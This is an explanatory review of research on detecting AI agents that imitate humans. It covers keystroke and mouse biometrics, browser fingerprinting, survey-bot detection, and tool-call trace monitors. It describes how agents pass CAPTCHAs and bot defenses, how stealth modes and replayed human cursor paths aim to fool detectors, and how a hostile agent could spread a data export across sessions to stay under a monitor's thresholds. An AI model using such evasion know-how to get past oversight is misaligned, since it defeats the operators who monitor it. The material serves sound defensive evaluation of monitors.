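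But the square-root law applies to imperfect imitators. An imitator who knows P exactly can match it and hide an amount proportional to the length of the record. Filler and colleagues think this unlikely for complex material such as digital media, because neither side knows the source perfectly. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns against treating the law as universal, since some reasonable models escape it. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a sender with write access to the cover can break the law. An AI agent is in a similar position because it produces its entire record. In the database example, the count can't reveal hostile reads that replace ordinary ones. The law therefore limits an agent only to the extent that its picture of normal behavior is wrong or its task forces it to depart from that picture.

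### What the imitator has to learn and do

An imitator usually has to learn P from recordings. Someone who estimates a victim's average hold time from 25 keystrokes will typically be off by 1/√25, or 0.2 standard deviations, which is the mismatch in the table. An imitator who records N keystrokes and forges n will typically miss the true average by √(n/N) times the standard error of an n-keystroke average. Detection therefore becomes more likely as the forged record grows longer than the recording.

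In *Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2019), a forger receives n genuine samples from an unknown distribution and must return a larger set that looks genuine to a verifier who knows the distribution exactly. If the samples have d features and follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, the forger can add at most about n/√d samples, up to a constant factor. With 1,000 recorded samples of 100 features each, that is on the order of 100 extra samples. The forger can reuse the recordings because the verifier hasn't seen them. If the verifier also has the originals, the forger's task becomes as hard as learning the distribution, which takes much more data. This is a reason for operators to keep past sessions, which the 2026 mouse study also used to catch replays from the same site.

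In practice, however, finite data has been a weak defense. With at most 200 stolen keystrokes, Rahman's team got most of their forgeries accepted in the worst case. The verifiers they attacked had only an estimate of the victim's distribution and did not run the best possible test. Axelrod's limit describes what an ideal verifier could do, and existing verifiers seem to fall far short of it.

An imitator is at a disadvantage if it copies the wrong source. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) defines statistical imitation by total variation distance and shows that this distance obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between an account owner and the average typist is therefore at most the owner's distance from the imitator plus the imitator's distance from the average typist. If the owner types unusually, an imitator who is very close to the average typist can't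 also be close to the owner.

The imitator also has to accomplish something. Cachin's model requires that Bob learn something from the hidden message, since otherwise Alice could escape notice by sending nothing. Let G be the set of sessions that achieve the hostile goal. If ordinary sessions fall in G with probability g and the imitator's do so with probability s, then flagging everything in G gives

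TV ≥ s − g

Suppose 1% of ordinary sessions export a company's customer list, and a hostile agent has to do so in 90% of its sessions. The total variation distance (TV) between ordinary and hostile sessions is then at least 0.89, however well the agent imitates everything else. A monitor that flags every export catches 90% of hostile sessions and falsely flags 1% of ordinary ones.

How much this helps depends on the goal. A bot that buys concert tickets has the same goal as thousands of customers, so s and g may be nearly equal. An agent that can export the list a few rows at a time may keep s close to g in each session, and the monitor then has to add up small differences over many sessions. The monitor must also measure something that the goal affects. A typing monitor records the same hold times whether the typist is exporting a customer list or writing a birthday message, so the constraint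 doesn't help most of the biometric systems in the experiments above.

### When hostile sessions are rare

When hostile sessions are rare, even an accurate monitor raises many false alerts, as in the earlier example of a website with 100 bots among its 10,000 visitors. Imitation makes matters worse. Suppose a service handles a million sessions, 1% of them hostile, and its monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 hostile sessions and flags 9,900 of the 990,000 ordinary ones, so 49% of its alerts are true. If h is the share of sessions that are hostile,

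share of alerts that are true = h × detection / [h × detection + (1 − h) × false alarms]

Now suppose that imitation cuts the detection rate to 60%. The monitor still produces 9,900 false alerts but only 6,000 true ones, so the share of true alerts falls to 38%. That fall is fairly mild compared with the rise in missed hostile sessions, from 500 to 4,000. An operator who judged the monitor only by its share of true alerts might not notice how many more hostile sessions it was missing.

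Lowering the threshold to restore the 95% detection rate would cause many more false alarms. If the scores of ordinary and hostile sessions follow bell curves of equal width, the false-alarm rate would rise to about 17.5%. The service would then get about 173,000 false alerts, and only 5% of all its alerts would be true.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. With one false alarm per 100,000 records, about 66% of the alarms are true if the detector catches everything, and 58% if it catches 70%. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% are true. The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate, and Axelsson expected staff to soon learn to ignore the alarms.

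Longer records would solve much of this problem if keystrokes were independent. A monitor would need about 390 keystrokes to catch 95% of sessions by the imitator with a 2 ms mismatch at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and only about 560 at a rate of 0.1%. At the lower rate, the service would have 990 false alerts instead of 9,900, and 91% of its alerts would be true. But if people's average hold times vary by 2 ms from one session to the next, the same monitor can't catch more than about 9% of the imitator's sessions at a 1% false-alarm rate, however long each session lasts.

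## Can websites tell today's AI agents from people?

In laboratory tests published in 2026, classifiers distinguished AI agents from people almost without error. But the agents had no instructions to pass as human, and most of them typed, scrolled and clicked in ways that no person does. It is much less certain how well the same classifiers would work on a public website.

Websites need such a method because few agents identify themselves. Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, studied traffic on banking, gaming, technology and travel sites from July to September 2026 and found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions carried no verified statement of identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). Many agents use ordinary browsers, and some run on their user's own computer, so the browser's name and network address may look normal.

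### Seven agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) is the most detailed test of agents' behavior. The researchers built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, adding keyboards to a shopping cart, and summarizing a forum thread in a reply. They gave each visitor a separate copy of the site at a random address, so they always knew who or what had produced each session.

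Seven agents made about 1,000 visits each. They were OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the agent in its Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did each task three times on their own computers. (That would make 504 sessions, but the paper counts 546.)

A script on each page recorded 50 behavioral features, such as hold times, scroll distances and the curvature of the cursor's path. It also recorded 418 features of the browser fingerprint, the device and software properties that a browser reveals to a website. Wang's team trained classifiers on 80% of the sessions and tested them on the other 20%. The classifiers had to identify each session as the work of a person or of one of seven agents.

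The team scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall. For a label such as "Manus", precision is the share of sessions the classifier labeled "Manus" that came from Manus, and recall is the share of Manus sessions it labeled correctly.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 120 test sessions came from Manus, and the classifier labels 100 sessions "Manus", 90 of them correctly. Precision is 90%, recall is 75%, and F1 is 0.82. The classifier's overall score is an average of the F1 scores for each class.

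F1 was 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone, 0.999 with behavior alone (about one mistake in 1,500 test sessions), and 1.000 with both. Fingerprints did worse mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome produced identical ones when they ran on the same Mac. No agent shared a fingerprint with a student, but the agents did not run on the students' computers. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that agents' and people's fingerprints would never overlap in practice.

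### What gave the agents away

Four of the agents typed at least some text one key at a time. The table shows how long they held each key on average, and the average gap between releasing one key and pressing the next. The typing speeds follow from those two averages.

| Source | Hold time | Gap before next key | Keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 ms | 120 ms | 5 |
| Manus | 53 ms | 1.4 ms | 18 |
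| Skyvern | 11 ms | 9.5 ms | 48 |
| Browser Use | 10 ms | 5.3 ms | 65 |
| Claude for Chrome | 0.9 ms | 0.6 ms | about 670 |

The agents' typing was also far more regular than the students'. The standard deviation was 27 ms for the students' hold times and 79 ms for their gaps, while both were below 1 ms for these four agents. The students often pressed a key before releasing the last one, but the classifier worked without this overlap, which the features didn't record.

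ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut for pasting even when its browser reported running on a Mac. Claude for Chrome normally filled in fields without any keystrokes. It typed only in the forum task, where the instructions were to type rather than paste, and it was the only agent that changed its method in response.

Some simple counts were of limited use in telling agents from people. Manus and Skyvern, for example, pressed the delete key about as often as people did. People were presumably correcting mistakes, while Manus was clearing fields before filling them and Skyvern repeatedly typed an entry, deleted all of it and typed another version.

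Agents scrolled in jumps. Some jumped straight to the item they wanted, probably because they had read the page's code and knew where it was. Others moved in several short bursts, which would suit an agent that works from screenshots and has to look again after each move. People generally scrolled longer and farther than agents, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded them on both measures.

The pointer gave the clearest signal. A person's cursor leaves a continuous trail between clicks, but with all seven agents, the cursor just appeared at the target for each click. The mouse monitors that Acien's team tested had to detect flaws in a forged path, whereas these agents left no path to examine.

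Most of these differences are automation artifacts, which the software driving the browser leaves regardless of the task. A constant hold time of 53 ms, for example, is not evidence of how a language model makes decisions. A routine software update could change these artifacts even if nobody was trying to evade detection. Deliberate imitation by agents is a separate and harder test for detectors.

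### How much the near-perfect score is worth

About 109 of the test sessions came from people. Even if the classifier got all of them right, that would be too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 2.7% of human sessions would have a one-in-twenty chance of classifying all 109 correctly. At that rate, a website with 10,000 human visits a day would wrongly flag about 270 of them.

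The sessions were not independent either. Each student contributed nine or ten, so a random 80–20 split puts some of nearly every student's sessions in the training data. The test therefore shows that the classifier can recognize more sessions from students in its training data, all undergraduates at one university. Other people may look more like agents. The combined classifier's most informative feature was whether the visitor had pasted anything, and many people paste addresses and passwords. Password managers also fill in fields without keystrokes, much as Claude for Chrome does.

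Wang's team tested how well the classifiers coped with a new task by training them on two tasks and testing them on the third.

| Task left out of training | F1, behavior only | F1, behavior and browser fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The classifier did much worse on an unfamiliar task when it used behavior alone. The paper gives only overall scores, so it is unclear how often the new errors involved mistaking people for agents or agents for people. If the classifier mostly mistook one agent for another, the errors would matter little to a site that only needs to tell whether a visitor is human. Adding the browser fingerprint seems to prevent this drop, but the agents visited from a few laboratory computers and cloud services whose fingerprints barely changed between tasks. An agent on a customer's own laptop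 would have a fingerprint that was not in the classifier's training data.

The behavioral classifier also needed about three minutes to reach its best accuracy, and the agents typically finished a task within that time. A site that relied on behavior alone would therefore get its most accurate result at about the time the agent finished. With fingerprints added, accuracy leveled off after about one minute.

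*FP-Agent* also includes a comparison with Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The researchers turned on the two controls for AI bots in Cloudflare's free service and ran the seven agents through the tasks again. Cloudflare stopped only Manus, and the other six finished. Manus was in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognized it from the way it identified itself.

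The comparison favored the classifier, which had trained on hundreds of sessions from each of the seven agents, while Cloudflare's free controls mainly block known AI crawlers. A website owner who switched on those controls would have missed most agents, but the comparison shows little about how well Cloudflare's paid products work.

### Recognizing agents without watching what they do

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) examined visitors' network addresses, the settings they offer when opening an encrypted (TLS) connection, their request headers and their browser fingerprints, without using behavior. A website can collect all of these within moments of a visitor's arrival, before the visitor types anything.

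The researchers set up test sites with different defenses and sent six agents to them in January and February 2026. The defenses included a file with a request that bots stay away, filters on the browser's name, two CAPTCHAs, a small computing puzzle and several Cloudflare products. Two sites combined several of these. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, passed every defense with both models the team tried. Claude for Chrome passed them all with one of its two models, but with the other it found the right place to click on one CAPTCHA and failed to click it. That CAPTCHA also stopped most of the other agents.

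A classifier trained on the same visits could still tell all the agents from people and from each other. It was 60% accurate using the network address alone, 45% using the TLS settings alone, and 81% using both. With the browser fingerprint and without either of those, it was 93% accurate, and with all the layers combined, 99.3%. Agents in the cloud were the easiest to recognize because they run on uniform machines. For example, ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, and Wang's team had independently recorded the same values.

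An agent can be easy to distinguish and still pass every defense, because a public defense has to admit millions of unfamiliar people and therefore has to allow a lot of unusual behavior. Fayolle's classifier, by contrast, only had to sort visits from a short list of tools it was trained on.

The human class was also very narrow, consisting of the researchers themselves browsing with Chrome and Firefox on two Linux laptops. The local agents ran on the same laptops, so hardware differences can't explain why the classifier could separate them from people. In this respect the test was stronger than Wang's. But the human data didn't reflect how varied real visitors' computers are, so the classifier might mistake a person with a rare setup for an agent.

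Two of the agents had optional stealth modes, meant to hide signs of automation. Both agents passed Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background, in their ordinary modes but failed it in stealth mode. One agent's stealth mode changed some of the properties its browser reported, producing combinations that are rare in real browsers. The other agent's stealth mode sent 98% of its visits from data-center addresses, compared with 2% in its ordinary cloud mode. However, one of the two agents passed Cloudflare's bot blocking in stealth mode but not in its ordinary mode.

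### Newer measurements

Studies published since *FP-Agent* have also reported high accuracy, but some of the behavior they recorded was different. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined network and behavioral data to identify six agents, human visitors and traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy. Their agents from Anthropic and Google had almost identical network traffic but differed in their mouse movements and key presses. The Claude agent in this study controls a computer through screenshots, unlike the browser extension in Wang's study. A missing cursor trail is therefore a property of particular products, and a website can't rely on it to detect every agent.

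Kang's team also designed pages to reveal how an agent reads a website. One had a button that appeared only when the cursor passed over a panel, though an agent that reads the page's code might find the button without hovering. Another was a quiz in which the hidden labels in the code didn't match the answers on the screen, so a visitor's choice could reveal which it was reading. These tests depend less on the timing of clicks and keystrokes, so they might keep working after an update changes how an agent types, but they would not expose an agent that reads only the screen.

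The 100% figure was for complete sessions. After three page requests, the classifier's F1 was only a little above 0.6. Network data contributed most to detection early on, and behavior helped more later.

Some websites now welcome agents but want to keep out simple scripts, so they need to tell the two apart. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, October 2026) recorded 720 visits to a shopping site by 12 people, six kinds of script and three kinds of agent. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks they had not trained on, which is more encouraging than the drop in Wang's study. They correctly identified all 24 human visits in the test, and every error confused a script with an agent. But with so few human visits, a monitor that wrongly flags one human visit in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time.

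None of these results will stay current for long. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed while Wang's team was studying it, and Fayolle's team saw several tools change within four months. Their agents also ran on models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, that have since been replaced. It is unknown whether newer agents still type and click the same way, and a monitor's operator would have to keep measuring to find out.

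### What websites actually use

In the spring of 2025, very few websites checked visitors' behavior this way. For a February 2026 workshop paper, *Finding Behavioural Biometrics Scripts on the Web Using Dynamic Taint Analysis*, Bara, Tariq and Hengartner searched for scripts that use typing or mouse movement to verify visitors. They modified a browser to track mouse and keyboard data from the moment a page records them until a script sends them to a server. They then used classifiers to flag suspicious scripts, which they inspected by hand.

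They successfully loaded the home pages of 13,278 of the 20,000 most popular websites and confirmed such scripts on 41 of them, or 0.31%. Another 25 sites had scripts they couldn't classify, and counting them would raise the figure to 0.50%. They also confirmed scripts on the login pages of 21 of 462 American banks, or 4.55%, compared with 0.65% of the same banks' home pages. On stores built with Shopify, an e-commerce service, they found an unidentified script on 37% of the checkout pages they reached. They suspect it checks behavior to prevent fraud, but they couldn't confirm this.

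Many more sites collect mouse or keyboard data than use it for security. On the popular sites, 2,913 scripts sent such data to a server, and the researchers confirmed only 50 as behavioral biometrics. Most of the rest seem to serve marketing and website analytics. The 0.31% figure is probably too low, because some sites blocked the researchers' crawler as a bot, and sites that block bots are more likely than most to monitor behavior.

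Cloudflare has since begun offering its business customers behavioral checks, which Elmore and Wolters describe on the company's behalf in *Introducing Precursor*. Cloudflare adds a script to a customer's pages as they pass through its network. The script records pointer movement, the timing of key presses (but not which keys), and whether the page is visible. Cloudflare's servers check these signals against each other. For example, keystrokes should occur only while a text field is selected. The evidence accumulates over the whole visit, so a bot can't clear its record by reloading the page. Cloudflare argues that bots can look human for a few seconds but have trouble doing so for an entire session.

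That argument is plausible, since small differences add up over a longer record, but Cloudflare has published no error rates to support it. In a later post, *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore report 206 million evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 zones, Cloudflare's term for the domains it manages. If one in a thousand were wrong, there would be 206,000 errors a day, although several might concern the same visitor.

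Lee and Elmore also report that behavior often shifts from human to agent and back within one session, for example when a shopper browses a store and then has an agent check out. Every session in Wang's and Fayolle's experiments came entirely from a person or entirely from a machine. A monitor trained on such sessions may handle mixed ones poorly, and a single label for the whole visit would be wrong for part of it.

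Akamai, another company that carries and protects web traffic, has described a research prototype that works from very few mouse events. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which treats each mouse event somewhat like a word in a sentence and learns which combinations are typical of agents. According to the company, agents take sparse, direct paths and often pause for two to three seconds between bursts of activity while the agent's language model chooses the next action. Unlike a fixed hold time, this pause comes from the language model's processing time, so it may survive changes to the browser software, but faster models would shorten it.

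The people whom Akamai's prototype mistook for agents tended to visit a page, click one link and leave. Akamai considers these errors reasonable because such visits resemble an agent's. It expects to reduce them with better training and by giving the classifier summaries of the time between events. That may help where the timing is informative, but a visit with a single click contains little evidence. A site that blocked such visits would turn away ordinary visitors, such as someone who follows a link to check a store's opening hours.

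In October 2026, the vendor Resemble AI reported a test on agents designed to hide that they were automated. It said its behavioral model caught at least 98.8% of them, while the six popular bot detectors it tried caught only 3.1% to 14.8%. Rijo (2026) points out in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that the company ran the test itself and did not publish the number of sessions, the agents it used, or how often its model flags people. Without that last figure, the 98.8% means little, since a model that flagged every visitor would catch 100% of agents.

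Operators can also compare many visitors at once. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from the security company Cequence. In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of automated traffic reached a telecom carrier's website. It grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000 within three weeks. The visitors signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, and their browsers looked like ordinary desktop ones.

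A browser update exposed them. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost zero to about 98% in 48 hours, as if one operator had updated a whole fleet of browsers together. This pattern was visible only across sessions. The carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring because more than 270,000 transactions in it had been scored as automated but not malicious.

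## What happens when AI agents imitate people?

In a July 2026 experiment, a detector caught every AI agent that imitated people, including agents whose cursors replayed recordings of real human movement. The detector was reacting to how the automation software delivered clicks and movements to the page, so the experiment shows very little about whether a detector can recognize human-like movement as fake.

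### Adding a label for agents

For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a common program for controlling browsers. The agent did ten tasks, such as filling in a form, logging in and following links on Wikipedia. The human data came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs. Real bot traffic with reliable labels is hard to get, so the team generated its bot data from assumed statistical distributions. Some of these bots never used the mouse, and others were meant to overlap with people in their behavior.

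The researchers first trained four detectors to separate people from bots. They then showed them the agents, which were in neither group.

| Detector | Agent sessions passed as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a transformer for tables of features | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees | 0% |

Detectors stopped missing agents when they were trained with a third label, "agent". Three types of classifier, each trained on ten random splits of the data, found every agent in their test sets and never labeled a person or a bot as an agent.

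Choudhary and colleagues attribute the original misses to the missing label, since a detector with labels only for people and bots has no correct label for an agent. But adding the label also meant adding agents to the training data, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of the two changes. The researchers concede in a footnote that a two-label detector would also catch agents if its training data included them as bots, so the improvement may have little to do with the number of labels. Monitors for typing and mouse movement also did very well against forgeries like those in their training data.

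XGBoost also fits the paper's explanation poorly, because it needed only two labels to catch every agent. The researchers call this a coincidence because XGBoost relied on missing scroll events and missing mouse movement before clicks, which they consider brittle clues. But their own three-label detectors used much the same clues.

A separate label does help a website that wants to admit agents and block other bots, but it didn't remove all the errors. The three-label detectors correctly identified 98.5% to 99.3% of the people and labeled the rest as bots. At that rate, they would mislabel 70 to 150 of every 10,000 human visitors, though the number could be quite different with real bots instead of simulated ones.

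### Five levels of imitation

The researchers then tested the three-label detectors at five levels of imitation, the lowest being none. Their attacker knew every feature the detector measured and had recordings of people in general, but couldn't look inside the trained model and didn't use the detector's verdicts to revise the imitation.

The detectors caught all 2,299 sessions in the test. Of these, 1,025 were unmodified, 150 followed simple rules for human-like behavior, 600 used movement from a neural network (half of them with further adjustments), and 524 replayed human cursor movement.

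The 1,274 imitations are the main evidence for this result, because about 70% of the unmodified sessions were in each detector's training data. The paper derives a detection rate of at least 99.98% from 22,990 correct predictions, but that total counts each session ten times, once for each retrained detector. A detector that misses one replay in 175 on average would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 524 replays.

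A miss rate below 1% would still be excellent, but all the sessions came from the same model and the same automation software. If that software leaves a trace in every session, an operator learns little more from 500 replays than from one, and can't learn from any of them what would happen with other software.

### What gave the imitators away

When a person moves a mouse to a button and clicks, the page receives a stream of small movements that ends at the click. A physical scroll wheel also produces its own events. Playwright, as the agents used it, did not produce these streams. According to the paper, even in the replay sessions, which followed a path taken from a person, the page received clicks without the usual movement before them, so the clicks could be identified as not coming from a person.

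Choudhary's team checked this by removing features one at a time and retraining a classifier after each removal. Measures of the path's shape, such as how directly the cursor traveled, were among the first removed. Removing the first eight features raised the overall F1 from 0.987 to 0.996, a difference of about four test sessions. Two features, the number of mouse movement events per second and the variation in click length, were enough to catch every agent at every level.

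The researchers had instead expected agents to be recognizable by a rhythm of pausing while the language model decided what to do, then acting in a burst. They designed four features to capture this rhythm, but all four turned out to be unnecessary because the classifier could already separate the groups perfectly without them. The pauses may therefore still carry information, which matters for detectors like Akamai's prototype.

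The two-feature result is probably a little optimistic. The researchers tried all 136 possible pairs of features, and only four pairs caught every agent. They chose among the pairs using the same imitation sessions on which they report the results, so a chosen pair will probably do somewhat worse on new sessions. With only two features, the classifiers also confused people with bots more often.

A classifier that used only the straightness of the cursor's path labeled every person, bot and agent as an agent. It therefore caught every agent, but because the three groups were equal in size, only a third of its labels were correct. It would still rate as highly as the best classifiers if they were judged only by the share of agents they caught.

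### Was it the software, the task or the recording?

In the human sessions, people solved CAPTCHAs using only the mouse, while the agents also typed, scrolled and moved between pages in theirs. A classifier could have reached a perfect score just by labeling every session that included typing as an agent session.

To address this possibility, Choudhary's team retrained the detectors on nine mouse features that make sense for both kinds of task, leaving out typing and scrolling. The detectors still caught every agent at all five levels, so they didn't need typing or scrolling data to do it. But people may move a mouse differently when solving a puzzle than when filling in a form, and the nine features would still pick up that difference.

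A bigger concern is that the two sets of recordings were made differently. The CAPTCHA collection stored cursor positions at fixed intervals, typically 240 times a second, and the researchers converted them to 60 a second. For the agents, they logged the events that a web page received. The number of movement events per second, one of the two features that remained at the end, may therefore depend on the recorder as well as on the visitor. It was also among the nine features in the retrained detectors, so that check can't show whether the recorder affected the result.

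Scrolling shows how easily such a difference can arise. The paper lists the absence of scroll-wheel events as one sign of an agent, but the people solving CAPTCHAs didn't scroll either. The variation in scrolling speed was recorded as zero for people and left blank for agents. A classifier can use that difference to tell the two groups apart, even though both entries here mean that nobody used a scroll wheel. The detectors worked without this feature, so it can't explain the whole result.

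The cursor movement in the replay sessions came from the same CAPTCHA collection as the human data, but from a part held back from training. So the detector accepted movement from this collection as human in its original form but rejected it when an agent played it back. Either the software changed how the movement reached the page, as the researchers believe, or the agents' recorder captured it differently, or both. To find out, they would have needed to record people doing the agents' ten tasks using the agents' recorder. Wang and colleagues did record people and agents on the same tasks with the same script, but their agents weren't imitating anyone.

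The researchers' explanation is still the most likely. Wang's agents also clicked without any cursor trail, and that study recorded everyone the same way. But if the explanation is right, the perfect score applies only to one way of controlling a browser. Choudhary and colleagues expect other programs built on the same control system to leave similar traces, but they say nobody has measured this yet. They also expect that agents that send input to the browser by a different route would probably escape their detector.

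The detector could be quite useful to operators today, because many agents run on software of this kind and most make no effort to hide. But the result isn't evidence that a good imitation of human movement is detectable, since each of the 1,274 imitations also gave the detector an easier clue.

### Agents with instructions to imitate people

The simplest way to get an agent to imitate a person is to instruct it to, and *AgentShield* (Ali, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with such instructions. To detect agents, it uses web forms, including one that reveals new fields as the visitor fills in earlier ones. On this form, a monitor can measure how much the cursor moves, how long the visitor holds each key, and how quickly the visitor reacts to a new field.

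In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026), the detectors flagged all 139 sessions from agents in their default setup and none of the 11 human sessions. The default agents averaged about 21 cursor movements per form, while people averaged 110 on the ordinary form and 175 on the one that revealed new fields. People took between 2 and 9 seconds to react to a new field.

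These 139 sessions exclude the agents instructed to imitate people, so they can't be used to measure how much the instructions helped. The human sample is also tiny, with 11 sessions from six of the study's own authors. A detector that wrongly flags 24% of human sessions would still flag none of these 11 about one time in twenty.

Instructions alone may not change much. They can affect which actions the language model chooses, but other software turns those actions into clicks and key presses. For example, Claude for Chrome followed Wang's instruction to type rather than paste, but it held each key for less than a millisecond. An agent told to act naturally might read more slowly or make a deliberate typing mistake and still produce keystrokes that no person could. This reasoning doesn't apply to agents that control the timing of their own input, and AgentShield left fully custom agents for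 future work.

Two other studies are mainly about evasion. In a benchmark of agents that operate phone apps, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that simple detection rules performed near chance when agents imitated people, while classifiers that combined many features mostly stayed accurate. Nilforushan and colleagues found that agents were still detectable when they changed only their browser or only their behavior. Agents that changed both passed every check tested, although the timing between actions remained a possible signal.

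Part of that timing, like the pauses that Akamai's prototype looks for, comes from the language model. In Xu and Li's shopping-site experiment, the median gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents, compared with 0.6 for people and 0.4 for scripts. Those agents weren't imitating people, but an agent that is slower than a person can't easily speed up, whereas a faster one can add delays.

Some of the scripts in that experiment posed as people, and none passed as human. This is mildly encouraging, but scripts that follow fixed rules are probably easier to catch than an agent that adapts to the page.

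### AI respondents in online surveys

Online surveys are a good place to look for agents imitating people outside the laboratory. Participants get paid for each survey, so they have a reason to let an AI tool answer for them. Researchers want to catch them because agents' answers can distort the results without anyone noticing.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, suggest logging typing speed and mouse movement, among other measures, but warn that automation tools may learn to imitate people. In a pilot for one of their own studies, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, and some of the answers were obviously from a chatbot.

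For the main study, the team added several defenses, including reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors partly on their behavior, and a question with white text that software could read but people couldn't see. Sixteen participants, or 1.6%, gave answers containing the keyword hidden in that text. Only two of the 16 (12.5%) had a low reCAPTCHA score, compared with 2.7% of all participants. The team also found identical nonsensical answers from a few participants who had passed every check.

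The behavioral score failed to flag 14 of the 16 participants counted as AI agents, but some of those 14 may have been people who moved the mouse and clicked the buttons themselves while an AI tool read the question and wrote the answer. Their behavior would then look human because a person was producing it. A behavioral monitor can at best identify who is operating the browser, while a survey researcher wants to know who wrote the answers.

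*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) studied this kind of mixed use. Participants whom the authors suspected of using a language model left the survey tab significantly more often than others. Unusually fast completion, a traditional sign of carelessness, did not identify them. The authors didn't analyze mouse movement and doubted it would be fully reliable, because much of the relevant activity happens outside the survey window.

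In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a fully automated AI respondent that gave coherent, plausible answers and evaded the detection methods tested. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response".

In a reply, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) agree that AI may pose challenges for surveys but argue that Westwood and two follow-up papers overstate the case and conflate different risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

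The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Westwood's experiment shows that an AI respondent can get through, but it doesn't measure how many do. The best evidence on that comes from a Prolific-funded study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Prolific's checker flagged all 125 surveys that the researchers had AI complete and none of the 124 that humans completed. The researchers then ran it on about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and it flagged fewer than 1%. At a thirteenth company, it flagged around 16% of 400 responses.

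The low rate at the 12 companies is good evidence that the checker seldom flags real people. Even if every flag there was wrong, its false-alarm rate would be at most about 1%. The low rate is weaker evidence that AI respondents are rare, because AI respondents that had learned to pass the checker would produce the same result. But the result from the thirteenth company suggests that many AI respondents don't evade the checker, and that their share of a sample depends heavily on its source.

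Some researchers have tried to detect AI respondents from timing alone. Van der Stigchel and colleagues examined the distribution of response times in one of their datasets and how each time related to the one before, and suggested that bots may already have been taking part. Chetverikov then showed that these patterns could not establish that bots were present. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original team accepted this criticism but demonstrated that bots created through prompting alone could complete three typical behavioral experiments.

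People can produce behavior that looks automated, which is an older reason to be careful with such accusations. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes an investigation of survey responses that looked automated. They came from people in other countries who spoke little or no English and were answering for the money. A monitor trained to treat their behavior as typical of bots would have correctly flagged the data as unreliable but misidentified who produced it.

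## Does the biometric evidence apply to monitoring what an agent does?

Many AI agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to a program such as a mail client, a database or a file system, and never use a keyboard or mouse. The company that runs the agent can log every call, so a monitor can analyze which actions the agent takes and in what order. Error rates from typing and mouse studies are a poor guide to how well this works. But much as in those studies, monitors of agents' actions do very well on attacks like those in their training data and much worse on others.

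### How a baseline of actions works

The record of one run, usually called a trace or trajectory, lists each tool the agent called, the arguments it supplied and what the tool returned. A simple monitor could learn from many normal runs how often each tool follows each other tool. Suppose that after an agent reads an invoice, its next call goes to the accounting database 90% of the time and to the mail program 1% of the time. The monitor could score each step as

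surprise = −log₂(probability of this call, given the previous one)

The database call then scores 0.15 bits and the mail call 6.6 bits. The monitor averages the scores over a run and compares the average with a threshold, much as a typing monitor does with scaled distances.

This score depends only on the names and order of the tools, so an email to a supplier gets the same score as an email to a thief. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) added a check on the content. Its monitor learns from logs collected between the agent and its tools, so it doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning. It uses past runs to work out which tools depend on which, and splits the runs into short, stable sequences. A language model then summarizes the conditions under which each sequence normally occurs.

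One test agent refers patients to hospital departments. If knee pain and arm pain have both led to orthopedics in past runs, the monitor derives a rule that allows the referral for either complaint. A new run has to follow a familiar sequence of steps and satisfy the rule for that sequence. The agent breaks the sequence if it consults a department before looking up the patient's symptoms. If it sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic, it breaks the rule even when the sequence is familiar.

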